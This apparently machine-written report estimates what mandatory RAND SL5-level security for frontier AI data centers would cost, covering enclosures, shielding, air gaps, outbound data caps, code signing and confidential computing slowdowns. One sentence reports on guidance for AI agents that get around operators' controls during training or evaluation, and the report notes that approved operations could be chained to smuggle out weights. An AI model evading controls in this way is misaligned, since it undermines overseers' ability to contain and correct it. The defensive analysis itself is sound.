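# The cost of mandatory high security for AI data centers, and who should pay it

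## What a high-security mandate would require

A frontier compute facility is a data center large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. The most sensitive thing inside it is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US policy research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It notes that a thief with the weights would need little more than the computing power to run them, which is far cheaper. The thief could also run them without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

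Companies have commercial reasons to guard model weights. The case for a government mandate is that the theft or sabotage of a very capable model could harm people with no stake in the company, and that a company considering only its own finances would spend too little to prevent it. A mandate would require the largest facilities to withstand theft or sabotage attempts by the most capable states.

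The cost could fall on several parties, because a facility often has more than one company in it. Under colocation, several companies rent space for their own equipment in one building, so the building owner and the cloud operator may be different firms. The operator may be a neocloud, a newer and smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. The AI developer rents those chips, and customers pay the developer. Taxpayers also pay if the government subsidizes security or buys the services. Google, by contrast, is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large cloud data centers worldwide. It owns buildings, runs a cloud and develops models, so it would pay whichever of those three roles the cost fell on. A developer that rents from a neocloud in someone else's building depends on two other companies, and the contract at each step may or may not settle who pays for a new legal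 requirement.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how much protection is enough uses a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. Each Security Level (SL) describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including those who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional attackers who are looking for easy opportunities and make a moderate effort.
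- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which mount only a handful of them.

RAND changes its wording from "likely" to "plausibly" at SL5, so a government that mandated SL5 would get only a plausible claim of protection.

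To build the scale, RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked the specialists how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then placed defenses against each method in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use it. The levels are cumulative, so SL5 includes everything in the four below it. Higher levels also require more redundancy, with two independent layers of security in the SL3 benchmark, four in SL4 and eight in SL5.

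A legislature could not copy RAND's benchmarks directly into a statute. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they address only the theft of weights, not sabotage. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. At those levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, most of the money spent above SL3 is wasted, and if the second is right, SL5 spending would not achieve its purpose. RAND's benchmarks are a synthesis of opinion that falls between these views, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they describe.

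### What the SL5 draft standard contains

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the closest thing to a rulebook for the top security level, though it is only a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project inside a US nonprofit that brings together AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and national security specialists. The task force wants AI developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

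On the physical side, any system with a network path to the protected models must be in a "red zone". This is a complete enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, built to an applicable part of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), where agencies handle highly classified material. Red zones need TEMPEST protection, meaning shielding and power filtering that keep electronic equipment from leaking information through its emissions. They also need interlocking entry doors that admit only authorized people, intrusion alarms with response times in minutes, and hardened, alarmed conduit for the most sensitive cables that leave the zone. Machines that process the protected models go into shielded racks. Because these requirements apply wherever the network reaches, a mandate on "data centers" would also cover some ordinary-looking office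 space, such as a researcher's office in San Francisco with a connection to the protected system.

The cyber and hardware requirements start with an air gap, meaning that the protected network has no connection to outside networks. Within that network, the model weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each confined to a single site. Only approved and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying out a large model would take impractically long even if every other defense failed. AI chips in the enclaves must protect data from their host computers, encrypt traffic between chips, and resist tampering. Links between sites need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Operators must also inspect components, assess suppliers, and hold outside data in a separate staging area until they have screened it for hidden attacks.

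The personnel requirements set five grades of vetting and monitoring. Only people in the top grade may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity. Critical operations on the protected models need two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because private employers cannot investigate a person's past the way a government can. The draft does not settle whether SL5 can be reached without government involvement in vetting.

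The draft has no legal force, and it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify compliance. The task force wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions to the large catalog of security controls that US federal agencies already use. It restricted this first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, hardware procurement and building up an organization. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. The total cost of the measures in version 0.1 would therefore be less than the cost of SL5.

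Several questions that the draft leaves open would change that price considerably. Those in its appendix include whether weight enclaves need separation at the level of the rack, the room or the building, how strong rack shielding has to be, how strictly the emissions rules should apply to red zones, and whether private self-certification gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. Which part of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the aim is to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research secrets. The draft does not estimate the cost of any of these choices. A cost estimate for SL5 made today has to assume an answer to each, so two careful estimates could differ widely.

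### Where the rules stand

The US government has started work on its own standards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, responded on July 27, 2026 with a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft compares AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for gaps. Private organizations may use it voluntarily. It covers only the computing environment: access, management, computation and data storage. A separate initiative is responsible for the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. The NIST draft therefore has no equivalent of the physical and personnel requirements that make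 up much of the SL5 draft.

The comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on September 25, 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early October. Even the final version would only be guidance, but federal contracts could make it binding. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that these contracts already require suppliers to follow other NIST publications that began as guidance. A requirement imposed this way would bind only firms that sell to the government. Wiley Rein also finds that the draft divides responsibility among data center operators, tenants and model owners, with operators responsible for the most. If a binding rule kept that division, the initial costs would tend to fall on operators.

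Other recent US steps also stop short of a mandate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instruction and get around an operator's controls during training or evaluation. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) reports on a proposal to give AI that status, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the lead. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and resources, which is closer to a subsidy than to an obligation.

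The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not specify a RAND security level. The United Kingdom classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and a bill introduced in November 2025 proposed legal security duties for the larger ones.

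### The security premium

A facility that meets a mandate will have spent a great deal on security, and some of that money would have gone out the door with no mandate at all. The security premium is the remainder, the cost of meeting a mandate beyond what the operator would have spent on security anyway:

premium = cost of the required measures − cost of those same measures that the operator would have bought regardless

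The premium from a mandate depends on how much of the required security the operator already planned to buy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a mandate requires measures costing $500 million at each of two identical data centers. An operator that already planned $300 million of them, perhaps because it wants defense contracts, faces a premium of $200 million. An operator that planned only $50 million of them faces a premium of $450 million.

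Nobody can observe what an operator would have done without a mandate. Today's practice is one possible baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* applies existing general standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST frameworks, to single-owner facilities that train frontier models. An estimator could assume that a competent operator meets those standards. RAND's experts also thought that many organizations already had many of the lower-level measures in place. Announced plans would give a higher baseline, since several AI developers have promised in published policies to strengthen security as their models grow more capable. How far to believe these promises is a judgment call that affects the cost estimate. If a government offered to reimburse the premium, every operator would also have a reason to understate the security it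 had already planned.

The premium consists of capital costs, which operators pay once to build and equip a facility, and operating costs, which they pay every year to run it. Capital costs include shielded enclosures, interlocking doors and special racks. Operating costs include guards, escorts, repeated background checks and the people who review alarms. Adding the two requires an assumption about how long each asset lasts. Ignoring interest, $100 million of shielding in a building used for 20 years comes to $5 million a year, while $100 million of security features in chips replaced after five years comes to $20 million a year. Some burdens, such as slower research behind an air gap or a facility that opens late, appear under neither heading in an operator's accounts and could exceed the construction bill.

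### Why SL3 and SL5 are different cost questions

A mandate at SL3 would mostly require measures that operators can already buy. RAND's benchmark for that level includes guarded or locked data centers, regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices, a program against insider threats, tightly restricted software for handling weights, and compliance with a NIST standard for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. Vendors and auditors can quote prices for most of this. The premium is uncertain mainly because it depends on how much of the list a given operator has already done. A well-run hyperscaler may have little left to do.

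Much of what SL5 requires has no market price. In 2024, RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found that commercial AI chips fell short of what they would require, and they advise operators to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed. The Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach SL5. The baseline therefore covers only the lower part of the cost, and nearly everything specific to SL5 counts as premium. This makes the baseline easier to settle than at SL3, though the cost is much harder to estimate.

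Operators cannot buy everything SL5 needs, however much they spend. Only the government and its contractors can get the strongest class of network encryption device or use the US program for trusted chip manufacturing, and only a government can grant a security clearance. If the final standard relied on any of these, the government would be supplying part of the security, regardless of who the law said should pay.

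An SL3 facility can still serve customers over the internet. The SL5 draft, by contrast, describes a network for developing, training and internally using models, with no publicly accessible components. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If SL5 were mandatory at every facility that runs a top model, operators could lose their customer business there unless engineers find a secure way to serve the public. Limiting the mandate to facilities where developers train and study their most capable models would avoid most of that loss and cover far fewer buildings.

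SL3 and SL5 also differ in how much lead time they need. An operator can add many SL3 measures to a working facility within its normal budget cycle. Thiergart and colleagues hold that some parts of SL5 cannot be installed on short notice, so companies designing facilities now have to decide whether to pay for enclosures and shielding before any government has asked for them.

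## What hardening adds to construction costs

No published source appears to isolate what SL5's physical requirements would add to the cost of a data center. The best available method is to start with the cost of an ordinary AI data center, list what the SL5 draft adds, and price those additions using government buildings that follow similar rules. On that method, hardening would raise the capital cost of a new frontier compute facility by roughly 3% to 25%, or about 10% on middle assumptions. These rough figures leave out several items that have no public price.

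### What an ordinary AI data center costs

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, maintains a public model of data center costs. In a May 2026 analysis of ownership costs, Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier used the model to estimate that a typical one-gigawatt (GW) facility costs $38 billion up front, or $38 million per megawatt (MW), and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Their hypothetical facility belongs to a US hyperscaler, draws its power from the grid, and uses only Nvidia GB200 NVL72 servers, which are rack-sized machines with 72 AI chips each.

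Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the $38 million into $26 million for servers and networking and $12 million (about 32%) for construction. Construction covers land, the structure, power and cooling equipment, and utility works such as substations.

Servers make up 60% of the yearly cost of owning and running the facility, which Epoch AI puts at $8.5 million per MW, so they cost $5.1 million per MW a year. Epoch calculates that yearly cost by multiplying the servers' purchase price by 0.24, which allows for their short life and the cost of capital. This implies a purchase price of about $21 million per MW. The other $5 million or so would be networking. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) lists power, cooling, and land and construction separately, and the table divides Epoch's $12 million for the building in proportion to that paper's midpoints.

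| Part of the data center | Approximate cost per MW | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 million | Arithmetic from Epoch AI's model |
| Networking | $5 million | Remainder of Epoch AI's $26 million |
| Power equipment | $5.8 million | Epoch AI's $12 million, van Berkel's proportions |
| Cooling | $2.7 million | Same |
| Land, structure and other works | $3.5 million | Same |

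The split of costs within the building is the least reliable part of this table. Van Berkel cites Epoch's data but gives compute hardware only 35% to 40% of the total cost, while Epoch gives all IT hardware about two-thirds. His listed items also add up to $39.5–63 billion per GW, but he states a total of $35–60 billion. His proportions are still good enough to show that machinery accounts for most of the building's cost. This matters for the premium because enclosures and radio shielding mostly add to the walls, floors and ceilings, which cost less than the machinery.

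KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts base construction at $6.7 million per MW in Spain and $8.5 million in the United Kingdom, the cheapest and most expensive markets in its sample. Equipment that the owner buys and the contractor installs adds $3.5 million to $3.8 million per MW in Europe, bringing the total to about $10 million in Spain and $12 million in the UK. These totals seem at first to support Epoch's $12 million.

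KPMG and Epoch count different things, though. KPMG priced buildings for ordinary cloud computing and left out tenant fit-out, substations and fiber connections. Epoch includes land, substations and external cabling, and allows an extra 7% to 10% for liquid cooling. If KPMG had counted the same things, its total would probably exceed Epoch's, so either building is cheaper in the United States or Epoch's figure is somewhat low. *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consultancy CRA, also uses about $12 million per MW for a hyperscale data center, which is plausible only if servers are excluded. About $12 million per MW therefore seems a reasonable working figure.

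Estimates of the total vary more. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of about $35 billion per GW. That includes $3.4 million per GB200 rack for compute hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, which makes the building's share 42%. Some of the $2.5 million may be networking, which Epoch counts with the servers. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the server manufacturer Foxconn of $47 billion per GW for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation. Foxconn expects up to 3,557 racks per GW at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost $32.4 billion, leaving 31% of the total for everything else.

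Some of this spread may come from what people mean by a gigawatt. Epoch's $38 billion is per GW of IT power, the power the computing equipment uses. Its figure is typically $30 billion per GW of total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads.

### What the SL5 draft adds

The SL5 draft calls for seven main physical additions whose costs grow with different factors, so two facilities with the same computing power could face quite different premiums. The cost drivers in this table are inferences from what each requirement covers.

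| Addition | What it involves | What its cost mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous enclosure | Walls, floor and ceiling with no gaps, soundproofing, and no windows unless safety codes require them | Floor area |
| Radio shielding | A barrier that keeps radio signals inside the red zone | Floor area, plus the number of pipes and cables that cross the barrier |
| Power conditioning | Dedicated equipment that stops an attacker from learning about the computing by watching the power line | Power |
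| Interlocking entry doors | Two-door vestibules with multi-factor authentication and sensors against tailgating | Number of entrances, and so of buildings and sites |
| Intrusion detection | Sensors at every entry point and motion detection inside | Floor area, plus a fixed cost per site |
| Protected cabling | Hardened, alarmed conduit for weight-enclave traffic that leaves a red zone | Length of the routes and number of buildings |
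| Shielded racks | Radio-shielded cabinets for machines that process the protected models | Rack count |

Treating the cost of the enclosure as proportional to floor area is a slight simplification. Wall area grows more slowly than floor area, so larger halls cost less to enclose per square foot of floor. A square hall with sides of length L and height h needs 2L² + 4Lh of barrier to cover its floor, ceiling and walls, or 2 + 4h/L square feet per square foot of floor. With a 20-foot ceiling, that ratio is 3.6 for a hall 50 feet on each side and about 2.2 for one 500 feet on each side.

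The cost of power conditioning per megawatt probably falls much less as facilities get larger. The equipment has to carry the load of everything inside the red zone, so a 1 GW facility needs about ten times as much of it as a 100 MW facility. Power and cooling are also where an AI data center differs most from the rooms that ICD 705 usually governs. A secure office needs little of either, but a large data hall needs thick power feeds and coolant pipes that pass through the shield, and the draft requires every such opening to preserve the integrity of the barrier.

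Doors cost little compared with the rest. At an invented price of $250,000 per vestibule, a hundred would cost $25 million, less than 0.1% of Epoch's $38 billion. KPMG points out that buildings on a campus can share gatehouses, control rooms and outer fences, so many sites would cost more to protect than one campus of the same total size. A campus with its computers in eight buildings would still need protected conduit for any weight-enclave traffic between them, whereas a single large building would not.

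In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, only racks inside the weight enclaves need shielding. These enclaves hold the machines that train, run, fine-tune or closely study the protected models. When the models write and carry out experiments, they use machines elsewhere on the protected network that don't need shielded racks. A facility that mainly trains and runs top models would need to shield most of its racks, while one that mainly runs such experiments could shield far fewer.

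An ordinary data center already has controlled entrances and alarms, so the security premium for those is only the cost of upgrading them. For radio shielding, emissions-grade power conditioning and shielded racks, the premium is nearly the full cost of the equipment.

### Prices from government buildings

The US government has built rooms to these standards for decades, and its planning documents include unit costs. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) gives average costs per square foot for the types of building that the military constructs most often. The averages cover basic anti-terrorism features and the conduits and trays for an intrusion detection system. They exclude the installation of that system, electronic security, anti-terrorism protection above the minimum, and cybersecurity, so they leave out much of what an SL5 mandate requires.

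An older document prices SCIF construction directly. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gave military planners a quick way to estimate what SCIF rules add to a project. It expired in 2014, so it is better evidence of proportions than of current prices. The planner adds up a set of factors and multiplies the sum by the cost per square foot of an ordinary office building. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more in the United States, the construction factors are:

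- 0.30 for size (smaller SCIFs get 0.40 or 0.60)
- 1.00 if the space needs TEMPEST shielding, or 0.30 if it needs only soundproofing
- 0.10 for labor

With shielding, the sum is 1.40, so the SCIF rules add 140% of the cost of an office building, compared with 70% without shielding. Shielding doubles the added cost for a large SCIF, and no other single choice in the Corps's model affects cost as much.

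The Corps adds a further charge for security staff, including a team that observes the construction work. For a large shielded SCIF in the highest risk category, this charge is another 1.30 times the cost of an office building. In the Corps's worked example, an unshielded SCIF of 7,500 square feet inside a US brigade headquarters, security staff cost $227 per square foot and the extra construction costs $202, on top of an office cost of $252. It is unclear whether an SL5 mandate would require this supervision, because the draft adopts only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705.

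These factors do not apply directly to a data center's budget, because most of that budget buys power and cooling machinery that an office does not have. Converting them requires an assumption about floor area. For illustration, the results below assume that a frontier compute facility has 5,000 square feet of red zone per MW, and they scale in proportion to that number. They also use the $252 office cost from the Corps's example.

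| Protection | Added cost per square foot | Added cost per MW | Rise in a $12 million building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure without shielding | $177 | $0.9 million | 7% |
| Enclosure with shielding | $353 | $1.8 million | 15% |
| Enclosure with shielding and the highest security staffing during construction | $681 | $3.4 million | 28% |

These are 2012 prices. If construction costs have doubled since then, which is a guess, the increases become 15%, 29% and 57%. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a more recent trade article in Area Development, puts the average cost of SCIF space at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At 5,000 square feet per MW, that is $1.75 million to $5 million per MW, or 15% to 42% of the building's cost. This range covers the full cost of the space, not just the added cost of hardening, so it overstates the premium for the same kind of room.

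The estimate may be too high, because economies of scale might go further than the Corps allowed. On the assumption above, a 1 GW facility would have 5 million square feet of red zone, a hundred times the minimum for the Corps's largest size category. But the Corps had offices in mind, and its model omits the costs of conditioning hundreds of megawatts, shielding racks, and protecting cabling between buildings. These omissions seem more serious than the missing economies of scale. Increases in building cost of 10%, 30% and 60% are reasonable low, middle and high cases, though the increase could exceed 60%.

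### From the building to the whole facility

Because the building is only part of the bill, a rise in its cost produces a smaller percentage rise in the total:

rise in total capital cost = building's share of the total × percentage rise in building cost

In a hypothetical example, a facility would cost $40 billion without hardening, and the building accounts for $10 billion (25%) of that. Hardening that raises the building's cost by 40% adds $4 billion, so the operator pays $44 billion in total, or 10% more (0.25 × 0.40).

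The next table repeats the calculation with shares from the three estimates above, which come from named sources or from arithmetic on their figures. The low, middle and high premiums use SCIF costs as a proxy and assume a floor area.

| Source of the share | Building's share | Total rises by (low, 10%) | Total rises by (middle, 30%) | Total rises by (high, 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, via Wccftech | 31% | 3% | 9% | 19% |
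| Epoch AI | 32% | 3% | 9% | 19% |
| Bernstein, via Investing.com | 42% | 4% | 13% | 25% |

With Epoch's figures, hardening adds $1.2 billion, $3.6 billion and $7.2 billion per GW in the three cases. The result depends much more on the choice of premium than on the choice of share, so a better estimate would need better data on hardening prices, and more work on the ordinary cost of data centers would help little.

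The percentage also depends on chip prices, which are unrelated to security. According to Investing.com, Nvidia estimates the total cost at $50–60 billion per GW, and Bernstein thinks Nvidia is looking ahead to future generations of chips. At that total, a $12 billion building would make up only 20% to 24% of the cost, and the middle case would add 6% or 7% to the total instead of 9%. The operator would still pay the same $3.6 billion, so dollars per MW are a steadier measure of what a mandate costs.

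Yearly costs rise by less than capital costs, because buildings outlast servers. Epoch AI multiplies the cost of a facility by 0.13 to get a yearly cost, compared with 0.24 for servers. The middle case of $3.6 billion therefore comes to about $470 million a year, or 5.5% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a 1 GW data center in Epoch's model. This estimate leaves out the extra staff who would run a hardened site and any revenue lost by opening late.

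The formula also holds server and networking costs constant, but SL5 would raise them too, through shielded racks and chips with stronger hardware protection. A fuller formula would add compute's share × the percentage rise in compute cost. Compute is 68% of the total in Epoch's model, so a 5% rise in its cost would add 3.4% to the total, slightly more than the low case for the whole building.

### Why denser racks cost less to shield

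Chip makers keep fitting more computing, and more power, into each rack. Fewer racks then supply the same number of megawatts, and the operator has fewer to shield:

shielding cost per MW = cost of shielding one rack ÷ power of one rack in MW

Van Berkel describes a 1 GW facility as 8,000 racks of 120 kilowatts each. For the newer Vera Rubin generation, Foxconn gives a maximum of 3,557 racks per GW. There seems to be no public price for a rack that meets the draft's shielding specification, so this estimate assumes an invented price of $100,000 per rack. At that price, shielding every rack would cost $800 million ($0.8 million per MW) in the facility Van Berkel describes and at most $356 million ($0.36 million per MW) in a 1 GW Vera Rubin facility.

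The gain from density may be smaller than this comparison implies. Bernstein's figures of $35 billion per GW and $5.9 million per rack imply only about 5,900 older racks per gigawatt, perhaps because Bernstein's gigawatt includes cooling and other equipment. From that base, the new generation cuts the number of racks by 40% rather than 56%. Denser racks may also cost more to shield, since more coolant and power must pass through each one. But the shielding cost per rack would have to rise to between 1.7 and 2.25 times its old level to cancel the saving.

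Density should also reduce the cost of the enclosure and its radio shielding. KPMG observes that floor area does not grow in proportion to computing power as data halls become denser, so each MW needs less wall, floor and ceiling. Density saves little on power conditioning, because the load is the same even when fewer racks share it.

The draft currently calls for radio shielding around the whole red zone and again around the racks in weight enclaves, but it leaves for later whether well-shielded racks could replace a shielded room. In the Corps's model, dropping the room's shielding would save about $0.9 million per MW at 2012 prices, or $1.8 million if prices have doubled. With 3.6 racks per MW, shielding only the racks would be cheaper than shielding only the room if each rack cost less than about $250,000 to $500,000 to shield. Engineers would need to determine whether shielding the racks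 alone gives enough protection, but if it does, the change could save around a billion dollars per GW.

### Sella Nevo's "tens of billions"

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national program to make SL5 possible. Nevo estimated that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". That figure covers whole facilities, not just their security, and Nevo does not separate out what ordinary facilities of the same size would cost.

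Nevo's figure of "tens of billions" is not enough to work out a security premium, because an ordinary 1 GW facility already costs that much. At Epoch's $38 million per MW, 1 GW without any special protection costs $38 billion. A $50 billion program could buy about 1.3 GW of ordinary capacity, 1.2 GW with the middle-case premium, or 1 GW with a 32% premium. Nevo doesn't specify the planned capacity, the number of facilities or whether the sum includes servers, all of which are needed to calculate the premium.

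Nevo also places full-scale construction at the end of a longer program, in which the government would own the facilities. A feasibility study would come first, to work out detailed construction requirements and check whether existing sites could be retrofitted. Small pilot facilities would follow, which would run models but not do the initial large-scale training. The pilots could supply a measured price for shielding and power conditioning around real AI hardware, which every estimate of the premium now lacks. Even a 10 MW pilot would help show whether hardening adds closer to 10% or 60% to the cost of the building.

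## What isolation and hardware protection cost in computing and research speed

Most of the cyber measures in the SL5 draft need little new equipment, so they add little to a construction budget. Once the data center is running, though, they reduce the chips' output and slow research. Published performance measurements appear to exist only for on-chip encryption, so estimates for the other measures have to start from the draft's requirements.

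### The air gap

An operator with an air gap needs its own copy of everything its staff and machines would normally fetch from the internet, such as code libraries and software updates. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks*, an article from a network security vendor, points out that most AI security tools rely on a connection for license checks, policy updates and lists of new threats. An organization that runs both connected and isolated systems ends up with separate tools and procedures for each. If nobody carries new threat lists across the gap by hand, the defenses on the isolated side go out of date.

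The largest loss is the work that an isolated network cannot do, such as serving the public or letting its models search the web and operate online services. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they wrote the draft mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect a frontier model to be worth more to such a developer for research than as a product. If they are right, the air gap costs little in lost sales. A developer that still earns most of its revenue from customers would need a second, connected facility, and could not run its protected models there.

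Isolation also makes it harder for people to work together. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from red zones, so two researchers at different sites could not video call each other from their desks about the system they are both working on.

### The cap on outgoing data

The hardware that limits how fast data leaves a weight enclave is probably cheap. The operator also has to monitor the traffic for hidden data and test whether weights can get out. The greater expense is the output that cannot leave. The draft does not set a number for the cap, but its logic gives a simple formula:

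maximum outgoing data rate = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable time to steal them

If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the developer wants theft to take at least a year, the cap on outgoing data is about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text per second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 2,600 to 6,000 tokens per second for a model running on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips under moderate to heavy load. The cap would let out the text of one to three such servers. A facility with 10,000 of them could release only one in several thousand of the tokens it generated.

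Some real cases would be less restrictive than this example. Asad and Grunseid's model was smaller than 1 terabyte, and a larger one would generate text more slowly. Text also compresses well, and a developer could raise the cap twelvefold by accepting that theft would take a month instead of a year. Even so, most of a large enclave's output would have to stay inside.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within the limit on outgoing data. The enclave could delete a model's intermediate reasoning and release only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. Systems that need a lot of data from the model could move into the enclave. The protected model could also send out high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models in the wider network would carry out. This saves bandwidth but gives part of the research to weaker models. The approach depends on the weights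 being much larger than the outputs people need, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not. Any data over the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, which would also restrict training across several sites.

### Approval and signing of code

AI researchers often work interactively, running a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing the next few lines. The draft prohibits this inside weight enclaves, because code must be tested and signed before it runs there. The direct expenses are the testing and signing systems and the people who review the code.

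The approval delay affects work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior). If approval took two hours and each experiment depended on the result of the last, a researcher could run at most four experiments in an eight-hour day, however short they were. Researchers could avoid some of the delay by having one flexible program approved and changing only its settings, but flexible programs are harder to check.

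Checking each program separately is also not enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to smuggle out weights. They see two promising defenses:

- The chip's firmware could refuse to run operations except in an approved order.
- Operators could allow only large bundled operations that engineers have verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This does not need a chip maker's help, but it may make the software more complicated to build.

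The draft leaves open whether either defense is practical for training or interpretability research.

The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where the protected models run the experiments they write. Code can run there without a full human review, in confined environments with limited privileges, so automated research would keep much of its speed.

### Screening of incoming data

Outside data, whether text, images, audio, video or code, stays in the staging area until automated screening clears it. The operator pays for the staging machines, the detection software and the people who review what the software flags. It must also record which version of the software screened each dataset, so it can rescan the data when detection improves.

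The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how many false alarms the detector raises. In a hypothetical facility that takes in 10 million documents a day, a detector that flags 0.1% of them would quarantine 10,000. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. The draft lets operators review a sample instead, which reduces the payroll but leaves more decisions to the software or more data in quarantine.

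Screening slows any work that needs fresh data, such as testing a model on a newly published benchmark or using a security fix for an open-source library. It is also the measure with the most doubtful benefit, because Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection does not stop sophisticated attackers. They also want operators to fund research into better methods, which adds to the cost.

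### Confidential computing and encrypted links

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside the chip. The data has to be readable there because methods of computing directly on encrypted data are still too slow for running large models, according to a paper on the subject by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic elsewhere describes confidential computing as one part of its effort to protect model weights.

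Recent Nvidia chips already offer a version of this protection and of the encrypted links that the SL5 draft requires, so the main drawback is lost speed. Two groups measured the slowdown in 2026 by running the same work with confidential computing on and off.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares normal and encrypted modes for inference (running a trained model) on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip. Encrypted mode reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, encrypted mode. In encrypted mode, users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer, and the larger model reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests.

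Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they describe their configurations in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The table shows both groups' results on the same basis, converted where necessary.

| Hardware and task | Model | Conditions | Normal output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, inference | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% |
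| One H100, inference | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| One B200, inference | Qwen3-8B | Standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200, inference | Qwen2.5-72B | Modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Four B200s, inference | MiniMax-M2.7 | Modified software, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, inference | MiniMax-M2.7 | Modified software, long answers | About 3% |
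| Eight B200s, inference | MiniMax-M2.7 | Modified software, short answers | 14% |
| Eight B200s, training | 41-billion-parameter model | 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Eight B200s, training | 41-billion-parameter model | 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Eight B200s, training | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Tuned | 10% |

Asad and Grunseid trace the losses to two causes. The first is a fixed delay on every command that the main processor sends to an AI chip. Encryption raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. When they ran a small model with standard software, each step of text generation needed about 185 commands. The extra 12 microseconds per command add up to 2.2 milliseconds per step, which accounts for nearly all of the measured rise from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The remedy is to record a long sequence of commands and send it as one. In a synthetic test, this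 reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

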